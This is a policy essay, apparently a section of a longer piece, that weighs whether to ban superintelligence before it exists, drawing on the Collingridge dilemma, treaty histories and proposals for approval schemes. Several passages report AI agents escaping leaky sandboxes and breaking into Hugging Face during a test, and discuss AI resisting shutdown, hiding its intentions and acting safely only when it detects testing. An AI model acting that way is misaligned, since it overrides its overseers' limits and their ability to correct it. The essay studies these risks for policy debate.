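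A 1925 law on jet engines would probably have gone badly. Its drafters knew about pistons and propellers, and might have set standards for carburettors and propeller blades, which a turbojet doesn't have. They would not have known to ask about metal fatigue in pressurised cabins. The first jet airliner, the de Havilland Comet, entered service in 1952, and in early 1954 two Comets broke up in flight, killing 56 people. Investigators put a Comet fuselage in a tank of water and repeatedly raised and lowered the pressure to simulate flights until the metal tore, which showed regulators what to test for.

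This history supports LeCun on detailed technical rules, but it doesn't show that all regulation should wait for the invention. His choice of 1930 also slightly weakens his example, because Frank Whittle filed his patent for a turbojet in January of that year and the first jet aircraft flew in 1939. Regulators who had waited for a credible design would have had less than ten years to prepare.

Some of the general rules already look like a conditional ban. As Lawfare notes in a discussion of AI regulation, the US Federal Aviation Administration must approve a new aeroplane before it enters service, which means its maker must first meet certain conditions. The Statement on Superintelligence has the same form but applies much earlier. An aircraft company can design, build and test a prototype before it gets full approval, whereas the Statement would prohibit development.

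A ban also requires less engineering knowledge than a safety standard. In 1925 a legislature could have forbidden airlines to carry passengers faster than 400 miles an hour without anyone knowing what a jet engine was. The law would have been clear but foolish, because it would have given up fast, cheap travel to prevent accidents that engineers later learned to prevent. This is the best use of LeCun's analogy against a ban, and it depends on the fact that jets were very beneficial and that people could recover from the accidents.

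### When a first failure cannot be corrected

Campaigners for a ban deny that the second of these facts would hold for superintelligence. After the Comet crashes, the airline could ground its fleet, and investigators had time to collect and study the wreckage. A superintelligence that had escaped human control might resist being switched off or studied. If it also killed or permanently disempowered people, nobody could build an improved version. LeCun's method of iterative refinement therefore works only if the early mistakes are survivable, which the turbojet comparison assumes and the campaigners dispute.

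LeCun has a separate argument for this assumption. According to Park, he said in Seoul that AI improves gradually in many areas, so an AI with superhuman powers could not suddenly appear and take over. If so, weaker systems will fail first, and engineers will learn from those failures.

The incidents of summer 2026, in which AI agents broke into other companies' systems, partly fit this picture. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), LeCun called them "totally preventable". In his view, the agents did what people had asked them to do, and the sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them, were "leaky and horribly designed". Nobody died, and developers can build better sandboxes. But if the incidents were so preventable, it isn't very reassuring that leading companies failed to prevent them. Lessons from weak systems may also apply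 poorly to strong ones. The metal in the water tank tore just as it did in the air, but a capable AI might behave differently if it could tell that someone was testing it.

So the analogy is a reasonable guide if AI's worst failures will resemble plane crashes, but it doesn't help a legislator decide whether they will.

### Restraint without a ban

Someone who thinks superintelligence is distant can still want the government to restrain AI companies, as the computer scientist and writer Cal Newport does. He posted *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (Newport, 2026) in September, after several Anthropic employees had said online that the kind of AI they were building could kill billions of people within a few years. Newport replied that nobody knows how to build superintelligence or whether it is possible, and that if it is possible, it is "many, many key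 technical innovations away". He dismissed the idea that models will program better versions of themselves as a trope from the 1960s.

These claims don't fit together very well. If nobody knows how to build superintelligence, nobody knows how many more innovations it needs, and it could be two or twenty. An idea's age doesn't count against it either.

Newport's case for intervention doesn't depend on how far off superintelligence is, so this criticism doesn't undermine it. He argues that people who believe they are racing to create the most powerful technology ever will care less about the damage they do on the way. He says OpenAI took a common type of software agent, added dangerous features, removed restrictions and released many copies into a poorly contained environment to do well on a hacking test. He compares this to sending a fleet of experimental self-driving cars onto a motorway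 in the hope that one will avoid crashing long enough to win a navigation contest. He expects further "cyber mayhem" rather than extinction, and he doubts that the companies will reform themselves.

This reasoning most naturally supports rules about how companies run dangerous experiments. It could also support a ban on *pursuing* superintelligence, even if superintelligence is impossible, because Newport blames the pursuit for the recklessness. But a company could easily stop using the word "superintelligence" and continue the same experiments.

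Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, argued against a ban in The Dispatch in December 2025. According to ITIF's summary, he argues that proposals for a ban rest on speculation, and that today's systems are powerful tools rather than autonomous threats. He thinks a ban would halt scientific progress and weaken the country's economy and security. He prefers more conventional oversight, in which the government would monitor incidents and audit high-risk systems. Inside Telecom's *Banning Superintelligent AI Is a Terrible Idea* reports that Castro's article calls restricting development "unilateral disarmament", a complaint that applies much more to a national ban than to a treaty.

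Castro is right that the danger is speculative, but so is the belief that superintelligence is far away. His description of today's systems is relevant to the Sanders-Casar bill, which would pause work on models like them, but much less so to a ban on superintelligence, which doesn't exist yet. Of his two remedies, audits can find a problem before anyone releases a system, but incident monitoring can only record harm that has already happened, so it depends on the same assumption as LeCun's iterative refinement.

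In *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray* (2023), Matt O'Shaughnessy wrote that nobody can conclusively prove or disprove that superintelligence will exist, and that evidence for it might emerge later. Until then, he wanted policymakers to be wary of expensive measures that would help only with superintelligence. He was doubtful partly because massive investment in self-driving vehicles had not yet paid off. Newport now lists cars that drive themselves through crowded cities among the most impressive AI systems. O'Shaughnessy's general advice may still be sound, but this kind of evidence can go out of date in less time than it takes to pass a law.

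### AI as normal technology

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have developed the fullest alternative to treating AI as a potential superintelligence. The Knight First Amendment Institute published it in April 2025 as *AI as Normal Technology*. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" doesn't mean trivial. They distinguish between inventing new AI methods, developing products, and getting people and organisations to adopt those products. They expect AI to take decades to transform the economy because each stage has its own speed limits.

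They also call superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized", which would put them among the sceptics of the previous section. But their policy advice doesn't depend on that claim. They expect AI to become far more advanced than it is now and say they don't know what will come after that. They compare themselves to people at the start of the Industrial Revolution, who could usefully have prepared for an industrial world but could not have predicted computers. A reviewer in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, takes this to mean that any preparation for superintelligence today would turn out to be misdirected.

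In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor restated their view in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. They wrote that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it, so governments, companies and users have many chances to intervene after a system exists. They think this would remain true even if AI began to improve itself. If they are right, a ban on development targets the wrong stage.

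The Hugging Face break-in is a problem for this view because OpenAI's agents did the damage during a test. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that letting agents reach the internet counts as deployment, even if the company calls it a test. But by that definition, deployment can begin inside the laboratory, before any outsider can intervene.

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the claim that organisations will be slow to adopt AI where mistakes are costly. Its example is Grok, the social network X's built-in chatbot, which called itself "MechaHitler" and posted graphic abuse for hours after an untested update. X took it down only briefly, and millions of people kept asking it for facts. This shows that a company can deploy AI carelessly on a huge scale, but it is weaker evidence about hospitals or power stations, where Narayanan and Kapoor most expect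 caution.

In May 2026 the pair turned to government powers, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They consider an intervention more extraordinary, and in need of a stronger justification, the more it does three things:

- restrict activity because of harms that people anticipate but have not yet seen;
- restrict people who are not directly responsible for those harms;
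- bypass the normal processes of government, for example by emergency declaration.

The Sanders-Casar bill clearly does the first. It doesn't do the third, because Congress would have to pass it in the usual way. Whether it does the second depends on the danger. If a terrorist misused a model, the developer would be only indirectly responsible, but if a developer's own system escaped control, the developer would be the obvious party to restrain.

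Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, society's capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. They would fund better cybersecurity in schools, hospitals and power grids, and stricter screening of orders for synthetic DNA. They argue that restricting access to AI gains only a few months, because competitors soon match the leading models. This is a good argument against trying to keep an existing capability secret, but a weaker one against a worldwide ban on superintelligence, because competitors would have less to copy if the leaders stopped. Their other worry applies to both policies, since one breakthrough that made training much cheaper could defeat the restrictions and leave a society that had relied on them unprepared.

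### Soon, but too poorly understood

Dean Ball considers most proposals for governing superintelligence premature and doubts that any statute could define it well, but he thinks it will probably arrive soon. In a September 2025 interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin, he put the chance of general superintelligence within 20 years at 80–90%, though he doubts that it would be a godlike machine that could instantly do anything.

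Ball's reason is that nobody understands the technology's shape or economics well enough. For instance, he doesn't know whether AI companies will become like utilities that sell a cheap commodity, or like Standard Oil, the monopoly that American courts broke up in 1911. A company worth $50 trillion would worry him greatly, and models that anyone can download and run might be a good defence against such concentrated power. A licensing law meant to stop rogue AI could wipe out those models and help create the monopoly. But Ball admits that freely available models might turn out to be terrible, and then the same law could be good.

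He fears that an early mistake would be hard to undo, because "regulation invites path dependency". An agency or a licensing system attracts staff, lawyers and companies that benefit from it and resist change. He also expects thresholds based on training compute to become outdated, and he would rather regulate companies than individual models. The thresholds so far do look arbitrary. The 2023 executive order that Lawfare discusses required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, which was more than any model had then used. The Sanders-Casar bill would pause work above a tenth of that, and nobody has shown that danger begins at either number.

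Ball doesn't oppose all early action. When he worked in government, he helped update rules on screening orders for synthetic DNA. Those rules are useful whether or not the person ordering a virus had help from an AI. He also changes his mind as evidence arrives. In 2024 he opposed California's SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to adopt safety plans and be able to shut the models down. A year later, after the new capabilities of "reasoning models" had impressed him, he supported SB 53, a lighter law built around published safety frameworks and incident reports.

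Ball's position shows that a ban can seem premature to someone who thinks the technology is close. He objects that legislators don't know the right rule, and a shorter forecast would not answer that. It would make his position harder to defend, however, because legislators would have less time to find out. Path dependency also applies to doing nothing, because AI companies will be much harder to regulate if they become as rich as Ball fears. He is most persuasive about detailed licensing systems, which are easy to get wrong and hard to remove. A ban that ended under stated conditions would require fewer guesses about how the industry will develop, although it would still need a workable definition of what it prohibited.

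### From "if" to "then"

The philosopher Alfred Nordmann made a more general complaint about speculative dangers in *If and Then*, a 2007 article on the ethics of nanotechnology. He criticised arguments that begin by supposing a technology might become possible, then treat it as certain to happen and conclude that its consequences demand attention now. Nordmann thought such arguments let imagined futures distract from the present, and that ethical concern is too scarce to waste on implausible ones.

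*We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026), by Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, urges governments to prohibit the technology before anyone can build it. It shifts from the conditional to the present tense in this way. Early on, superintelligent AIs "would be vastly more capable than humans", but by the end superintelligence "is an unprecedented national security threat". Sceptics can make the opposite mistake and infer from the lack of a design that there is nothing worth discussing, as LeCun arguably does when he compares the debate to one about the sex of angels.

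Rebecca Roache, a philosopher then at Oxford, replied to Nordmann in *Ethics, Speculation, and Values* (2008). She argued that if ethicists avoided speculative scenarios, they would leave new science to develop without ethical guidance and rule out some of the most important ethical projects. She called speculation a red herring and said that effort should go where it protects or creates the most value, which may mean working on an unlikely problem if enough is at stake.

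An example with invented numbers shows how much each of them gets right. Suppose a ban costs 1 unit and would certainly prevent a disaster costing 1,000 units, if that disaster were otherwise going to happen. Someone who forgets the "if" will think the ban is worth a thousand times its cost. If the chance of the disaster is really 1%, the expected benefit is 10 units, so that person has exaggerated it a hundredfold, as Nordmann would complain. But the ban is still worth ten times its cost, which is Roache's point. If the chance is 0.01%, the expected benefit is 0.1 units and the ban isn't worth having. Neither philosopher offers a way to tell which case a legislator faces.

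## The case for banning it before it exists

Campaigners for a ban think legislators won't find out in time whether superintelligence is near, distant or impossible. They argue that a ban has to come before the technology because a failure might be impossible to undo, and soon because AI gets harder to control with every year of delay.

The case for an early ban depends on both arguments. If a failure would be final, a ban must be in force before superintelligence exists, but legislators could wait until the year before if they could tell which year that was. And many technologies, such as washing machines, get harder to control as they spread, but no one wishes governments had banned them at the start.

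### No second attempt

Max Tegmark has long illustrated the first argument with the history of fire. In a 2018 TED talk, he said that people invented fire, repeatedly made mistakes with it, and then invented the fire extinguisher. This approach is essentially LeCun's iterative refinement. Tegmark thinks it is a terrible way to handle nuclear weapons or AI that can outthink people, because humanity might not recover from the first mistake.

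In his 2024 essay *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Yoshua Bengio answers people who think regulation can wait because human-level AI is decades away. He says nobody can rule out that adding some trick to current methods will be enough to reach it. More importantly, in his view, nobody knows when such AI will arrive, while laws, regulatory bodies and treaties take many years, if not decades, to set up. He mentions that most AI researchers, himself included, had thought ChatGPT's abilities were decades away.

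That surprise is good evidence that expert forecasts are unreliable, but they could be wrong in either direction. Bengio accepts this and says progress could also stall. His essay calls for regulation, treaties and safety research rather than a ban, though he signed the Statement on Superintelligence the following year.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, who published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025, are just as uncertain about dates. In *Why a research ban?*, on the book's website, they write that AI might need one more breakthrough, or five, before it can do AI research and build smarter AI. If it needs only one, there may be very little warning. When world leaders at the UN called for reining in the race, Anthony Aguirre, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute with Tegmark, welcomed their talk of pacing and coordination but said the situation was urgent enough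 to need practical solutions (*World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, 2026).

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and both sides see the incident as support for their position. Two months later, in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) urged governments to act "instead of waiting for another warning shot". LeCun saw the break-in as a preventable mistake of the kind engineers learn from.

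### The Collingridge dilemma

The British scholar David Collingridge described the general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He thought people rarely know a technology's harms while they are still able to change it. Early on they face an information problem, because nobody can yet foresee the effects. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) quotes him as saying that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". Later they face a power problem, because by the time the need for change is obvious, the technology is so entrenched that changing it is slow and expensive.

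Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 a government could easily have changed how people designed and used cars, because there were so few. But *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) explains that nobody then could have anticipated the air pollution, the lead in petrol or the dependence on oil. Collingridge noted that a British royal commission of the period thought the worst problem was the dust that cars threw up from untarred roads. By 1980 everyone could see the real problems, but towns, jobs and other industries had grown up around the car, and changing a technology that entrenched means changing many others.

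In the case of lead, the information problem was less severe than the dilemma suggests. American companies began selling petrol with a lead additive in 1923 to stop engines knocking, and several refinery workers soon died of lead poisoning. According to *ETHYL*, a history of the dispute, Alice Hamilton of Harvard and Yandell Henderson of Yale warned that leaded petrol was a public health question and called for safer alternatives. General Motors and Standard Oil replied that the additive was dangerous only in concentrated form. The Public Health Service appointed an expert committee, but it did not investigate the alternatives.

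Industry-friendly science then helped to keep the additive on sale. In their 2018 reassessment, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Genus and Stirling describe the "Kehoe problem", in which a few experts dominate a field. It is named after the leading authority on lead in the 1930s, whose findings led to a mistaken limit for safe exposure. By the 1970s refineries and older engines relied on the additive. In *Policy-Induced Technology Adoption*, Kerr and Newell studied American refineries from 1971 to 1995 as they gradually removed it. The United States ended sales for road vehicles only in 1996, about 70 years after Hamilton's warning.

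This history supports the campaigners' case, because qualified people gave an early warning and acting on it would have been fairly cheap. But the useful ban in 1925 would have covered only one additive. Banning cars in 1908 would also have prevented the lead poisoning, but society would have lost the enormous benefits of cars. Campaigners would say that superintelligence is like the additive, because the rest of AI can do without it. Someone who expects most of AI's benefits to come from the most capable systems would say it is more like the car.

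### Whether the dilemma is as bad as it sounds

Collingridge's critics think the dilemma can often be overcome. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, reviews several decades of experience and finds that rich democracies have managed many new risks well. New technologies often do harm in familiar ways, such as by releasing the same chemicals as older ones, so regulators who understand a pollutant can control it whatever machine it comes from. Engineers in nuclear power and aviation couldn't work out every way a disaster could happen, so they added layers of redundant protection.

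The article also discusses possible catastrophes from research such as early genetic engineering. Experts could barely estimate those risks, but they had strong means of controlling them. Public agencies paid for much of the work, and the researchers belonged to a small, close community, so a moratorium was feasible. The article counts these cases as successes only tentatively, because everyone may have been lucky.

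The risk from superintelligence is as poorly understood as theirs, but the means of control are weaker because competing private companies fund the leading AI research. The article also lists AI among "weakly defined" technologies, where one name covers many activities and laws tend to ban the wrong ones. It says scientists easily worked around clumsy attempts to ban cloning and stem-cell research.

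In *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, Liebert and Schmidt (2010) complain that Collingridge never specified what he meant by "early" and "late". The complaint applies to AI, because it is early to regulate superintelligence but late to regulate the AI industry, which is already rich. Legislators could therefore have both too little information about the product and too little power over its makers. But nobody has yet organised their life or business around superintelligence, as people had around cars by 1980, so a narrow ban would take away nothing that people already use.

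### Decisions that are easy to correct

People who cite Collingridge's dilemma usually omit his answer to it. He thought early prediction was hopeless, so people should prefer decisions they can easily correct. As Croy quotes him, a decision is easy to correct when "the mistake can be discovered quickly and cheaply" and the mistake's costs are small and easy to eliminate. Collingridge also advised keeping several options open and moving in small steps. Genus and Stirling note that he wanted people to avoid any decision they couldn't take incrementally.

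If superintelligence could escape human control, building it might be a mistake that nobody could correct, and one that would be slow to discover if the system hid its intentions. It would fail Collingridge's test about as badly as anything could, so by that standard nobody should build it.

A permanent ban would also be hard to correct. If it were a mistake, people might never find out, because they would not see the medicines or discoveries that the banned systems would have produced. Ball's worry about path dependency also applies, since officials and companies that did well under a ban would resist its repeal. But a ban can usually be reversed, at least legally. Congress can repeal a law, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a country leave with three months' notice. If superintelligence could kill everyone, wrongly allowing it would therefore be harder to undo than wrongly banning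 it, although a repeal would not help people who had already died of diseases that superintelligence might have cured.

A ban with review dates would be easier to correct than a permanent one. The Statement's ban has no review dates, but it is conditional, so it would be easier to correct than the Sanders-Casar bill's permanent ban. The Statement's first condition, scientific consensus on safety, may be hard to meet if Ball is right that researchers must build much of a superintelligence to learn whether it is safe.

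Croy finds a deeper problem with the remedy. Flexibility takes money and time, and people cannot decide how much they need without knowing roughly how bad and how frequent the mistakes will be. Someone in 1908 who couldn't foresee smog couldn't have judged what a system for monitoring it was worth. So Collingridge's advice relies on the predictions he wanted to avoid. Croy suggests making rough predictions, trusting them more as experience accumulates, and ensuring that at least some of the options people pursue are easy to correct. This means nobody can use Collingridge's rule to avoid arguing about how dangerous superintelligence would be.

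Liebert and Schmidt think that the rule, taken seriously, could stop people from developing new technologies at all. Genus and Stirling are more sympathetic, and regret that researchers who cite the dilemma rarely engage with Collingridge's ideas about flexibility and democratic accountability. But they admit that small steps fit badly with problems such as climate change, which call for urgent, large-scale action. Campaigners would count superintelligence among these problems.

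van de Poel (2015), in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, favours another version of the remedy, in which society introduces a technology gradually and watches what happens. Like Nordmann, he warns that people who try to anticipate harms instead can end up concentrating on scenarios that are "morally thrilling but very unlikely". But gradual introduction has the same weakness as LeCun's iterative refinement, because it works only if the early failures are survivable.

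### Money, dependence and politics

AI shows some signs of becoming entrenched as Collingridge described. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together increased their capital spending from roughly $150 billion in 2023 to around $400 billion in 2025, much of it for AI data centres. OpenAI reported 100 million weekly users of ChatGPT in November 2023 and 800 million in October 2025. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's Greg Brockman and others backed Leading the Future, a new political fund with more than $100 million to support candidates friendly to the industry.

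Collingridge also described how investment can create the demand that seems to justify it, which he called the "hedging circle". Electricity planners expect demand to grow, so they build extra power stations just in case. Consumers then use more electricity because it is plentiful, which makes the forecast look correct. AI could follow the same pattern if companies build data centres for expected demand and then look for ways to use them.

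Most of this dependence is on AI that already exists, and a narrow ban on superintelligence would let people keep their chatbots. But Miotti quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, calling it "a superintelligence research company", so some investors are betting on the technology that campaigners want to prohibit.

Governments have also become more willing to intervene. In the same article, Miotti reports that the Trump administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's models, Mythos and Fable 5, and that the company had to disable both. He also counts more than 150 lawmakers in Britain and Canada who want binding limits on superintelligence. Few politicians had heard of the idea five years earlier. Public alarm is rising along with economic dependence, so a ban may not get politically harder each year.

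### Better algorithms and cheaper chips

The technical case for hurrying is stronger. Miotti thinks governments could enforce a ban today because advanced AI needs so much equipment. Nvidia designs most of the leading chips, and TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all the best ones, using machines that only ASML in the Netherlands builds. Large data centres use as much power as small cities, and the Federation of American Scientists mapped the construction of one in the United Arab Emirates from freely available satellite images.

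Collingridge saw large units, high capital costs and specialised infrastructure as signs that a technology is hard to correct. These features also make it easier to inspect. Miotti fears that this advantage could disappear within a few years, as algorithms improve and chips become smaller and more efficient. Monitoring might then be impossible, and terrorists might be able to build superintelligence too.

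MIRI makes the same argument about algorithms in more detail. In *Why a research ban?*, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a single 2017 paper described an algorithm that made it practical to train useful AI on specialised commercial hardware, and so started the boom in language models. Another such advance might let people train powerful AI on ordinary consumer hardware. Governments would then have to monitor far more people, and their monitoring would fail sooner.

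A rough calculation shows how quickly this could happen. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language modelling had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, the requirement falls by a factor of about 180 in five years:

$$2^{60/8} = 2^{7.5} \approx 180$$

The Sanders-Casar bill's threshold of 10^25 operations would have to fall to about 5.5 × 10^22 after five years to catch equally capable systems. At 2025 chip rental prices, a training run at the lower threshold would cost about $100,000 instead of $20 million. Inspectors would have to watch university departments and small firms as well as the few dozen companies they had watched before. The estimate is very uncertain. The compute needed for a given capability could plausibly halve every five to 14 months, so the threshold might have to fall by a factor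 of anywhere from about 20 to 4,000 over five years. The trend may also not apply to superintelligence, since nobody knows how much compute that would take.

A ban that limited only hardware would become more intrusive or less effective each year, even if governments adopted it tomorrow, because researchers would keep finding better algorithms. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore want to ban that research too. They accept that no law can stop scientists from thinking, but guess that making it illegal to publish new algorithms would deter about 99.9% of people and nearly all corporations. They would leave the rest to the police and intelligence agencies, who would treat them like anyone who tried to enrich uranium in a garage.

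The guess about deterrence may be too optimistic, but a ban would surely slow the research, because companies would stop funding it openly. The uranium comparison is weaker, because an enricher has to obtain uranium, while an algorithm can be sent by email. A research ban would also be much broader than a ban on superintelligence, since better algorithms also make translation and medical imaging cheaper. In the United States, it would face a serious First Amendment challenge. It would also do poorly on Collingridge's test, since its mistakes would be very hard to detect when people didn't know which ideas they had missed.

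### How long treaties take

Bengio's claim that treaties are slow is easy to check against well-known agreements on weapons and dangerous substances. The starting dates below are partly a matter of choice, because informal talks often began earlier.

| Treaty | Formal talks or first draft | Open for signature | In force | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | October 1958 | August 1963 | October 1963 | 5 years |
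| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | August 1965 | July 1968 | March 1970 | 4½ years |
| Biological Weapons Convention | July 1969 | April 1972 | March 1975 | nearly 6 years |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | March 1980 | January 1993 | April 1997 | 17 years |
| Montreal Protocol (ozone) | December 1986 | September 1987 | January 1989 | 2 years |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | January 1994 | September 1996 | not yet | over 32 years so far |
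| Mine Ban Treaty | October 1996 | December 1997 | March 1999 | 2½ years |

The median is five years, so Bengio is right about "many years", and sometimes about "decades". A treaty can also enter into force without the important countries. China and France joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty only in 1992, and the United States, Russia and China have never joined the Mine Ban Treaty. Compliance can take longer still. The United States, for example, destroyed the last of its declared chemical weapons only in 2023. National laws can be much quicker, but a national ban would leave developers in other countries free to continue.

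Miotti cites two of these treaties as precedents in his articles. In June 2026 he wrote that people had also doubted nuclear non-proliferation, yet nobody has detonated a nuclear weapon in a conflict since 1945. That is true, but four more countries have acquired them since the non-proliferation treaty opened for signature. If a single superintelligence could be fatal, a ban would have to work better than that treaty has.

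The other precedent is ozone. A caption in *The AI Ban We Need* (Miotti, 2025) describes the ozone hole as an existential threat that ended "when the world quickly came together". The Montreal Protocol was the fastest of the seven treaties, but chemists had published their warning about the gases responsible in 1974, and governments had been discussing a broader ozone agreement since 1982. The protocol is a good precedent for acting quickly once the evidence is fairly clear, but the gases had already been on the market for decades.

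Fear can also speed up treaty negotiations. After nearly five years of talks about nuclear testing, negotiators in Moscow finished the text of the Partial Test Ban Treaty in less than two weeks in July 1963, nine months after the Cuban missile crisis. But they already knew what they disagreed about, and they avoided the hardest dispute, over inspections, by leaving out underground tests. A superintelligence treaty could not avoid inspections as easily, because much of the work happens inside data centres. The test ban is therefore weak support for a sceptic's view that governments will act fast enough if superintelligence becomes an obvious danger.

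### The evidence dilemma

The International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs and about 30 countries back, describes an AI version of Collingridge's problem. Its first full edition, published in January 2025, calls this the "evidence dilemma". If policymakers act early on limited evidence, their measures may prove ineffective or unnecessary. If they wait for stronger evidence, they may leave society unprepared, or even be too late to reduce the risk.

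Collingridge worried that a technology would become entrenched over years or decades. The report's reason for haste is slightly different. Its example is a sudden leap in what AI can do, which could catch governments unprepared even if nobody depended on the technology yet. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) describes the related "pacing problem", in which legal institutions cannot keep up with technological change. Generative AI spread so fast that many of its risks became apparent only after companies had deployed it widely.

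The report describes ways to soften the dilemma but does not recommend a ban or any other particular policy. These include early-warning systems, rules that require specific protections once evidence of a risk appears, and requirements that developers show a system is safe before they release it. The first two work only if the evidence arrives before the harm and leaves enough time to respond. The third puts the burden of proof on developers, as the Statement does, but it applies at release, so it would not cover a system that escaped during testing, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026.

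## Positions between banning now and waiting

Legislators could pass restrictions on superintelligence that start later, end sooner or depend on evidence, rather than banning it today or doing nothing until someone is about to build it. Even Newport, who doesn't think the leading labs can build superintelligence, wants some restraint. Each of the designs below answers only part of the prematurity objection.

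### Making developers show that a system is safe

In Shapira's November 2025 debate, Tegmark proposed an approval scheme as an alternative to defining superintelligence. A regulator, which he called an "FDA for AI" after the US Food and Drug Administration, would list harms that society won't accept, such as helping terrorists make bioweapons or overthrowing the government. If credible experts thought a system might cause one of these harms, its developer would have to persuade independent experts that the risk was acceptably small.

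Tegmark's example was thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness that caused severe birth defects. He argued that a rule against medicines that cause babies to be born without limbs would be a silly response, because the next bad drug might damage their kidneys instead. Thalidomide harmed more than 10,000 babies worldwide but only about 17 in the United States, not over 100,000 as Tegmark said. The American number was low because Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, kept refusing to approve the drug. This history supports Tegmark better than his own version does, because Kelsey didn't know about the birth defects when she first refused. She thought the company hadn't shown that the drug was safe. An approval scheme can therefore stop a harm that nobody has foreseen, which is a good reply to people who say superintelligence is too poorly understood to regulate.

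Ball replied that regulators don't normally ask anyone to prove a negative. The Federal Aviation Administration asks manufacturers for positive evidence about a plane's parts, such as the chemistry of the turbine blades, rather than proof that the plane will never crash. Ball doubts that equivalent evidence exists for a system that can do almost anything. Tegmark answered that the government can ask for one high-level number and let companies work out how to achieve it. He said that nuclear companies must calculate that the risk of a meltdown is below one in 10,000 years before they start building.

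Getting such a number for an AI system by testing would be very hard. If a system gets through *n* independent trials without a failure, we can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing that the chance of catastrophe is less than one in 10,000 per year would take about 30,000 years of operation without a catastrophe, spread over many copies. Reactor designers avoid this problem by combining the failure rates of pumps, valves and other parts that they understand. Nobody understands the inside of a large AI model that well. The trials would also be weak evidence if the system behaved safely only because it detected the test.

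Ball is right that developers couldn't meet the standard today. But Tegmark would tell them to come back when they could, so his scheme would work as a ban until then. He seems to expect this, since he said that he and three students had studied the most popular method for controlling a superintelligence and found that it failed 92% of the time even in their most optimistic scenario.

Ball's point that researchers must build much of a superintelligence to learn whether it is safe also applies to approval before development. To get approval, developers would need evidence that they could get only by developing the system. Drug companies handle a similar problem by running small trials before large ones. An AI regulator could likewise approve one small step at a time, which would work if the danger grew gradually. The regulator would have to approve the building as well as the launch, because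 a system might escape during testing. Tegmark was vague about whether approval should cover both. His reactor example concerns building, but the "very light requirement" he would start with applies only before launch.

Ball feared that if the law let only a specially approved group do this research, the group would have a monopoly, perhaps as a "global governmental cartel". This is a serious objection to a ban that exempts a single laboratory, but a weaker one to licences that anyone can earn. Tegmark pointed out that biologists need special facilities and prior approval for their most dangerous experiments, and many separate institutions run such facilities. Still, the richest companies would find it easiest to pay for the required tests.

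Ball also worried that the regulator's job would grow, as unions and threatened industries pressed it to block useful systems that might eliminate jobs. He said that if the Supreme Court had to vote on whether each new model was likely to take over the world, he would oppose the law but wouldn't worry about the outcome. A narrow question would therefore remove much of his practical concern, and Tegmark said he would be happy to start with only the question of whether a system might overthrow the US government.

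Tegmark and Ball disagree mostly about how dangerous AI is. Tegmark put the chance of losing control at over 90% without an FDA-like regulator. Ball put the chance of doom at about 0.01%, though Nathan Labenz, who hosts the Cognitive Revolution podcast, reports that Ball later said he had made the number up on the spot. Labenz signed the Statement on Superintelligence but dislikes the idea of such a regulator, so even people who share Tegmark's fears may not want his proposal.

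The scheme largely avoids the objection that superintelligence is an incoherent concept, because officials would judge harms instead. People who think superintelligence is impossible or distant could still complain that developers of ordinary systems would have to go through the process now.

### Duties that start when a capability appears

One answer to people who think a ban is premature is an if-then commitment, which Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, described in a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment. A developer agrees in advance to take specific precautions or stop if a model can do something dangerous. For example, if a model could guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction, its developer would have to ensure that ordinary users couldn't easily get it to do so.

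Many companies already have policies of this kind. Sixteen signed safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, developers name in advance the capabilities that would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. To test for such a capability, they can have novices simulate the main steps of a biological attack, some with the model's help and some without, and compare their success. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to follow their published frameworks but lets them choose their own thresholds.

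Legislators could apply the same idea to superintelligence by passing a law now that would halt work on any system able to do most AI research without human help. If no such system ever appears, the halt will never take effect, and people who think superintelligence is impossible or distant will have lost very little. If one appears in two years, the law will already be in place. Sceptics who want to wait until superintelligence is close should therefore find this design hard to reject. As Open Philanthropy notes, conditional rules are compatible with a range of beliefs about AI progress.

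A ban that takes effect when AI reaches a chosen capability does little for people who think superintelligence is too poorly understood to ban. Someone has to choose a capability that appears before the danger does, but not so early that the law stops useful work. Someone also has to measure it, and Open Philanthropy warned that capability evaluations are "not on track for the role they are expected to play". If the chosen capability appeared only six months before superintelligence, a country that had a law but no inspectors or treaty partners would not have enough time to find them.

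Companies can ignore voluntary commitments. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders quotes pledges by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to halt development under certain conditions, and complains that the companies didn't act on them.

### A high bar instead of a permanent ban

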